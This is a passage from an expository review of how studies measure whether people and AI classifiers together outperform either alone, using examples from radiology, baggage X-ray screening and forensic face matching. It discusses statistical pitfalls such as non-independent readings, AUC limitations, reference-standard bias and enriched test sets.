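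Suppose 10 readers judge 200 images, the average gain is 4 percentage points, and the three standard deviations are 5, 20 and 40 points. The standard error is 2.3 points, and the 95% interval is about −0.5 to 8.5. Treating the 2,000 readings as independent would give a standard error of 1.0 and an interval from 2 to 6, leading to the wrong conclusion that chance could not explain the gain. Ten times as many images would lower the correct standard error only to 1.7, because there would still be ten readers.

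This mistake is hard to correct later. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a review of programs that look for lung nodules on CT scans, pooled studies that all used this design. None of the studies published the figures needed to account for repeated readers and images, so the review's confidence intervals are probably too narrow.

The order of the readings matters too. In *Validation of a Deep Learning Model for Detecting Chest Pathologies*, three readers judged chest X-rays alone and then, a month later, with a program's help. Because the aided session always came second, practice could explain part of any gain. Starting half of the readers with the program would remove this problem.

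Results also depend on who the readers are. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, a program's advice clearly helped novices but not certified screeners, although the difference between the two groups' gains could have been due to chance. A test on students may therefore overstate how much a program would help professionals.

### What an AUC can hide

The AUC is the average sensitivity across every possible false-alarm rate, from 0% to 100%. A screening clinic works at a false-alarm rate of a few per cent, so most of that average comes from settings it would never use. A pair can therefore have a higher AUC than the classifier and still find fewer cancers in practice. Here is an invented example, in which the pair's scores for cancers vary less than the classifier's:

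| | AUC | Sensitivity at 80% specificity | Sensitivity at 97% specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.856 | 74% | 35% |
| Pair | 0.885 | 82% | 21% |

Similar AUCs can also conceal very different behaviour. Khoruzhaya, Sakharova and colleagues (2025), in *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, studied three commercial programs that look for bleeding in the brain on CT scans from 67 Moscow hospitals. The last two columns below apply the programs' results to 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have a haemorrhage:

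| | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 0.926 | 97.4% | 75.4% | 2.6 | 221 |
| Program 2 | 0.935 | 95.4% | 91.2% | 4.6 | 79 |
| Program 3 | 0.917 | 93.2% | 92.3% | 6.8 | 69 |

To choose between them, a hospital has to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one miss. If that number is k, the total cost is

$$\text{cost} = k \times \text{misses} + \text{false alarms}$$

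With k at 20, the programs' totals are 273, 171 and 205, so the second program is best because its total is lowest. With k at 100, the totals are 481, 539 and 749, and the first program is best. These rankings are only illustrative, because each program judged different scans and the differences in sensitivity could be due to chance. Researchers can use the same sum to compare a pair with either member alone when one has higher sensitivity and the other higher specificity.

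The value of k also determines the best operating point. If the scores are well-calibrated probabilities, the hospital should flag an image when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(k + 1). The 10% threshold for ovarian tumours corresponds to a k of 9.

Anyone who chooses a threshold implies a value for k, even without discussing it. CREATE (2022), a research centre at the University of Southern California, makes this criticism of airport security, arguing that officials base decisions on unstated trade-offs that may not give the best safety or be acceptable to everyone affected.

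### Fair rivals

A pair shows complementarity if it beats both the person and the classifier working alone. But a hospital could instead hire a second radiologist, buy a second classifier or adjust the operating point of the classifier it has. The pair should also have to beat these alternatives at the same cost.

We can compare some of them using the two-signal formula. Suppose every judge has a d′ of 2, and their errors have the correlations that Steyvers and colleagues measured on distorted photographs.

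| | Combined d′ | Sensitivity at 90% specificity | Human readings per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 2.00 | 76% | 0 |
| Two classifiers | 2.16 | 81% | 0 |
| One person | 2.00 | 76% | 1 |
| Two people | 2.22 | 83% | 2 |
| Person and classifier | 2.45 | 88% | 1 |

On these figures, the person and the classifier beat two people and need half the human work. Two classifiers need no human work, so the hospital has to decide whether an extra 7 percentage points of sensitivity is worth having a person read every image.

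The table assumes that each pair combines its evidence perfectly, and people who see a machine's advice usually don't. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (McCarley, 2020) describes experiments in which people working with an accurate aid used the available evidence much less efficiently than pairs of people did. A hospital should therefore test the pair directly against its rivals when it can. In breast screening, the usual rival is two radiologists, with a third to settle disagreements.

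The test should also include the classifier at its best operating point, not just its factory setting. If readers spend 20% longer on each image when they use the classifier, unaided readers should get 20% more time too.

Ferrario and colleagues want studies to report the size of a gain together with the time, effort and training it requires. They call a gain that is worth these resources "efficient complementarity".

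### A study with no unaided radiologists

The Moscow study lacked a comparison, which limits the conclusions that can be drawn from it. It covered 3,409 scans, 1,101 of which showed a haemorrhage. Radiologists had the program's results available when they wrote their reports, but they didn't have to use them.

| | Haemorrhages missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Programs alone | 45 | 293 |
| Radiologists with a program available | 12 | 4 |

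In the Moscow study, radiologists with a program available clearly beat the programs alone. However, the study did not measure radiologists without a program, so it cannot show whether the pair beat them too. Khoruzhaya and colleagues cite another study in which radiologists were right on 99.2% of scans with a program and 99.5% without. The Moscow radiologists were right on 99.5%, the same as the unaided radiologists in that study, so the program may have added nothing.

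The paper emphasizes that the radiologists and the programs never missed the same haemorrhage, but this is no evidence that their errors were unusually different. If their misses had been unrelated, we would expect only about 0.5 shared misses (12 × 45 / 1,101), and there would be none about 60% of the time.

The programs had flagged all 12 haemorrhages that the radiologists missed. If the hospitals had treated a scan as positive whenever either the program or the radiologist flagged it, they would have found all 12, but false alarms would have risen from 4 to 297. That is about 24 extra false alarms for each extra haemorrhage. A hospital might accept this for a life-threatening emergency, but it should find out whether a second radiologist could find the same haemorrhages with fewer false alarms.

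### Bias in the reference standard

Two experts decided which of the Moscow scans showed a haemorrhage, and they could see both the radiologist's report and the program's result. In doubtful cases they may have sided with their colleague's report, which would make the radiologists look more accurate than they were. They may also have looked less carefully at scans where neither the radiologist nor the program had reported a haemorrhage, which would hide any haemorrhages that both had missed.

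A more obvious case of circularity involves X-rays of cats and dogs. A commentary on *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists* points out that the study took the majority opinion as the truth and counted the tested program's own reading toward that majority.

Biopsies don't remove the problem when a reader decides who gets one. Suppose a radiologist and a program each find 70 of 100 tumours, 54 of them the same. Every tumour the radiologist finds is biopsied and recorded. Follow-up reveals 15 of the 30 that the radiologist missed, including 8 of the 16 that only the program found. The radiologist then appears to have found 82% of the recorded tumours (70 of 85) and the program 73% (62 of 85), although each found 70% of all the tumours. The Danish comparison has this bias.

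Many screening studies don't follow up women whose screenings were negative. Of the 13 studies reviewed in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, only seven checked negative screenings against a cancer registry. The other six counted only cancers found at screening.

A study that scores whole images can credit a program for a correct answer it reached for the wrong reason. *Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process* notes that a program can miss a tumour and mark a harmless spot elsewhere on the same mammogram, and such a study will count this as a success. Researchers can prevent this by requiring the mark to be on the tumour.

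### Test sets with too many cancers

Fewer than 1% of screening mammograms show a cancer, so researchers often add more cancers to a test set to keep its size manageable. *Clinical Performance Tradeoffs of ChatGPT-5.2 Thinking (OpenAI) Compared with Radiologist Interpretation* used 100 examinations that had all led to a biopsy. This gave every case a firm diagnosis but excluded the normal mammograms that make up most of screening. According to the paper, the specificity and accuracy it reports do not carry over to screening.

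Adding cancers to a test also changes how readily readers should flag an image. Consider a reader with a d′ of 2 who regards a miss as being as bad as 20 false alarms. If half of the images show cancer, the reader's best operating point has a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 31%. If only 1% show cancer, the best sensitivity is 58% and the specificity is 96%. Real readers probably adjust less than this, but those who know or guess that a test contains many cancers may well flag more images than they would at work.

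The program's flags are also more likely to be correct in such a test than in ordinary screening. If half the images show cancer, a program with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% is right about 89% of the time when it flags an image. In ordinary screening, where 1% of women have cancer, its flags are right about 7% of the time. Readers who learn to trust the flags during the test could recall many women needlessly in a clinic.

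Researchers who have separate accuracy figures for cancers and normal images can recalculate accuracy for the ordinary mix of patients, but they can't calculate how people would behave with that mix. To test behaviour, they need images in roughly ordinary proportions or a trial in a clinic.

### Rules fitted to the test images

If researchers try several combination rules on a few images and report the best one, some of that rule's gain will be due to luck. The same was probably true of the best of the 16 systems in the early glance experiment.

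A large sample reduces this kind of luck, but the rule may still fail elsewhere. In *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, researchers chose the program's operating points using the same screenings they tested it on. They warn that these settings may not suit a screening service with different women or working practices. They also simulated how radiologists would settle disagreements with the program, so the study didn't measure how using it would change radiologists' behavior.

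### Invented errors

Some experiments simulate the classifier, which lets researchers control how often it is wrong and on which images, but the simulated errors may be unlike those of a real program. *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) points out that earlier face-matching experiments assigned errors to pairs of photographs without regard to how similar the faces were. A real system makes errors when two different people look alike or when two photographs of the same person look different.

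People tend to find the same pairs of photographs hard. When both photographs showed the same person, the correlation between people's accuracy and a real network's similarity score was 0.56. If a classifier's errors were placed at random, they would overlap less with people's errors, so the person and classifier would have more to gain from working together.

Carragher and Hancock based their simulated systems on that network's scores, but they had to invent the errors because the network had classified every pair correctly. Their last experiment compared two systems that were each right on 90.5% of the pairs. One was wrong only on pairs that people found easy, and the other only on pairs that people found hard.

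| | People alone | People with the system | System alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong on pairs that people found easy | 75.3% | 82.9% | 90.5% |
| Wrong on pairs that people found hard | 76.5% | 83.1% | 90.5% |

People could have scored nearly 100% with the first system by following it except where it was obviously wrong. Instead, they improved by about the same amount with both systems and did worse than either system alone. So where the systems made errors mattered little here, though it could matter more to experts or to people with more practice.

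### How much of the possible gain did the pair achieve?

A pair that passes the test may still waste much of the information its members have. The simplest measure of this waste is how far the pair falls below the either-right ceiling, but that ceiling assumes someone who always knows which of the two is right. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a fairer benchmark, an ideal decision-maker with only the information available at the time. This decision-maker sees the image and both answers, and knows from past cases how often each party is right in similar cases.

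In the example of 1,000 images, the person and the classifier disagree on 220. Suppose the person is sure about 80 of these and right on 60 of those, and is unsure about the other 140 and right on 40 of those. The ideal decision-maker follows the person when the person is sure and the classifier otherwise. This gives 160 correct answers on the disputed images and 910 overall. Twenty of the 80 "sure" answers are wrong, but nothing distinguishes them from the other 60, so no decision-maker with this information could do better.

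| | Correct answers out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 870 |
| Actual pair | 890 |
| Ideal decision-maker who sides with the person only as often as the actual pair | 900 |
| Ideal decision-maker | 910 |
| Either-right ceiling | 970 |

The actual pair got 20 of the 40 possible extra correct answers, or half. Measured against the either-right ceiling, it got only a fifth.

The middle row separates two reasons for the shortfall. The actual pair sided with the person on 60 disputed images, when siding with the person on 80 would have been best. An ideal decision-maker limited to 60 would choose them from the "sure" answers, get 45 of them right and reach 900 correct answers. So the pair lost 10 correct answers by siding with the person too rarely, which Guo and colleagues call "reliance loss", and another 10 by choosing the wrong 60 images, which they call "discrimination loss". Encouraging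 people to overrule the classifier more often could reduce only the reliance loss.

They applied the method to earlier experiments on text. In one, people used an AI's advice to spot fake hotel reviews. The ideal decision-maker hardly beat the AI alone, so the experiment could not have shown much complementarity, however well people used the advice. In another, people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The pairs did better than either alone but achieved only a small part of the possible gain. People followed the AI slightly too often, but this caused little of the loss, most of which came from following it on the wrong questions.

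The benchmark is harder to calculate for images because no two are the same. If researchers treat each image as its own category, the ideal decision-maker can look up whether the person or the classifier was right, and the benchmark rises to the either-right ceiling, the share of images that at least one of them got right. Guo and colleagues use that figure as an upper limit. For a lower limit, they group similar cases, find the better party in each group, and check the result on cases they held back.

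*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the same group, drops the assumption that the pair must choose one of the two answers. Like the work of Amin and colleagues, it measures how much one party's information would add to the other's if someone used both ideally. For chest X-rays, the reference standard was heart-related blood tests, which neither the radiologists nor the networks influenced. Each of the five networks added information to the radiologists' reports, and the reports added information to every network.

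They also reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether videos were deepfakes. The program's predictions contained about 65% of the useful information available, people's own answers about 15%, and their answers after seeing the program's prediction about 30%. Even an ideal decision-maker would learn less from the assisted answers than from the program's prediction, so people had discarded much of the information in that prediction.

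### Measuring efficiency with baggage X-rays

Another way to measure wasted information is to compare people with simple models of how they might use advice. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, set out seven such models. Each predicts a pair's performance from the d′ of the person and of the machine aid. For a person with a d′ of 2 and an aid that is right on 93% of images and gives only yes-or-no answers, four of them predict the following:

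| How the person uses the aid | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusts the evidence required, by the ideal amount, after each yes or no | 94.7% | 3.23 |
| Always follows the better party, here the aid | 93.0% | 2.95 |
| Follows the aid in 93% of disagreements, chosen at random | 92.4% | 2.86 |
| Tosses a coin for each disagreement | 88.6% | 2.41 |

This person would be right on 84.1% of images alone. All four methods therefore improve on the person alone, but only the first achieves complementarity. Bartlett and McCarley asked people whether an image had more blue or orange dots, with help from an aid of this accuracy. They performed most like the two least efficient models, whether the aid gave only an answer or also indicated how strong its evidence was.

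In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task*, Boskemper, Bartlett and McCarley (2022) repeated the comparison with a more realistic task. Participants looked for knives in colour X-rays of luggage, with and without an aid that was right 93% of the time. Their performance with the aid was closest to what the coin-toss model predicts. Across three experiments, the team varied when the advice appeared, how sure participants could be of what the target looked like, and how common knives were, but performance stayed about the same.

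People may not have chosen at random, since someone who overrules the aid for poor reasons could end up with the same score. Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, applied the models to Carragher and Hancock's data and again found that people's performance was closest to that of the least efficient models.
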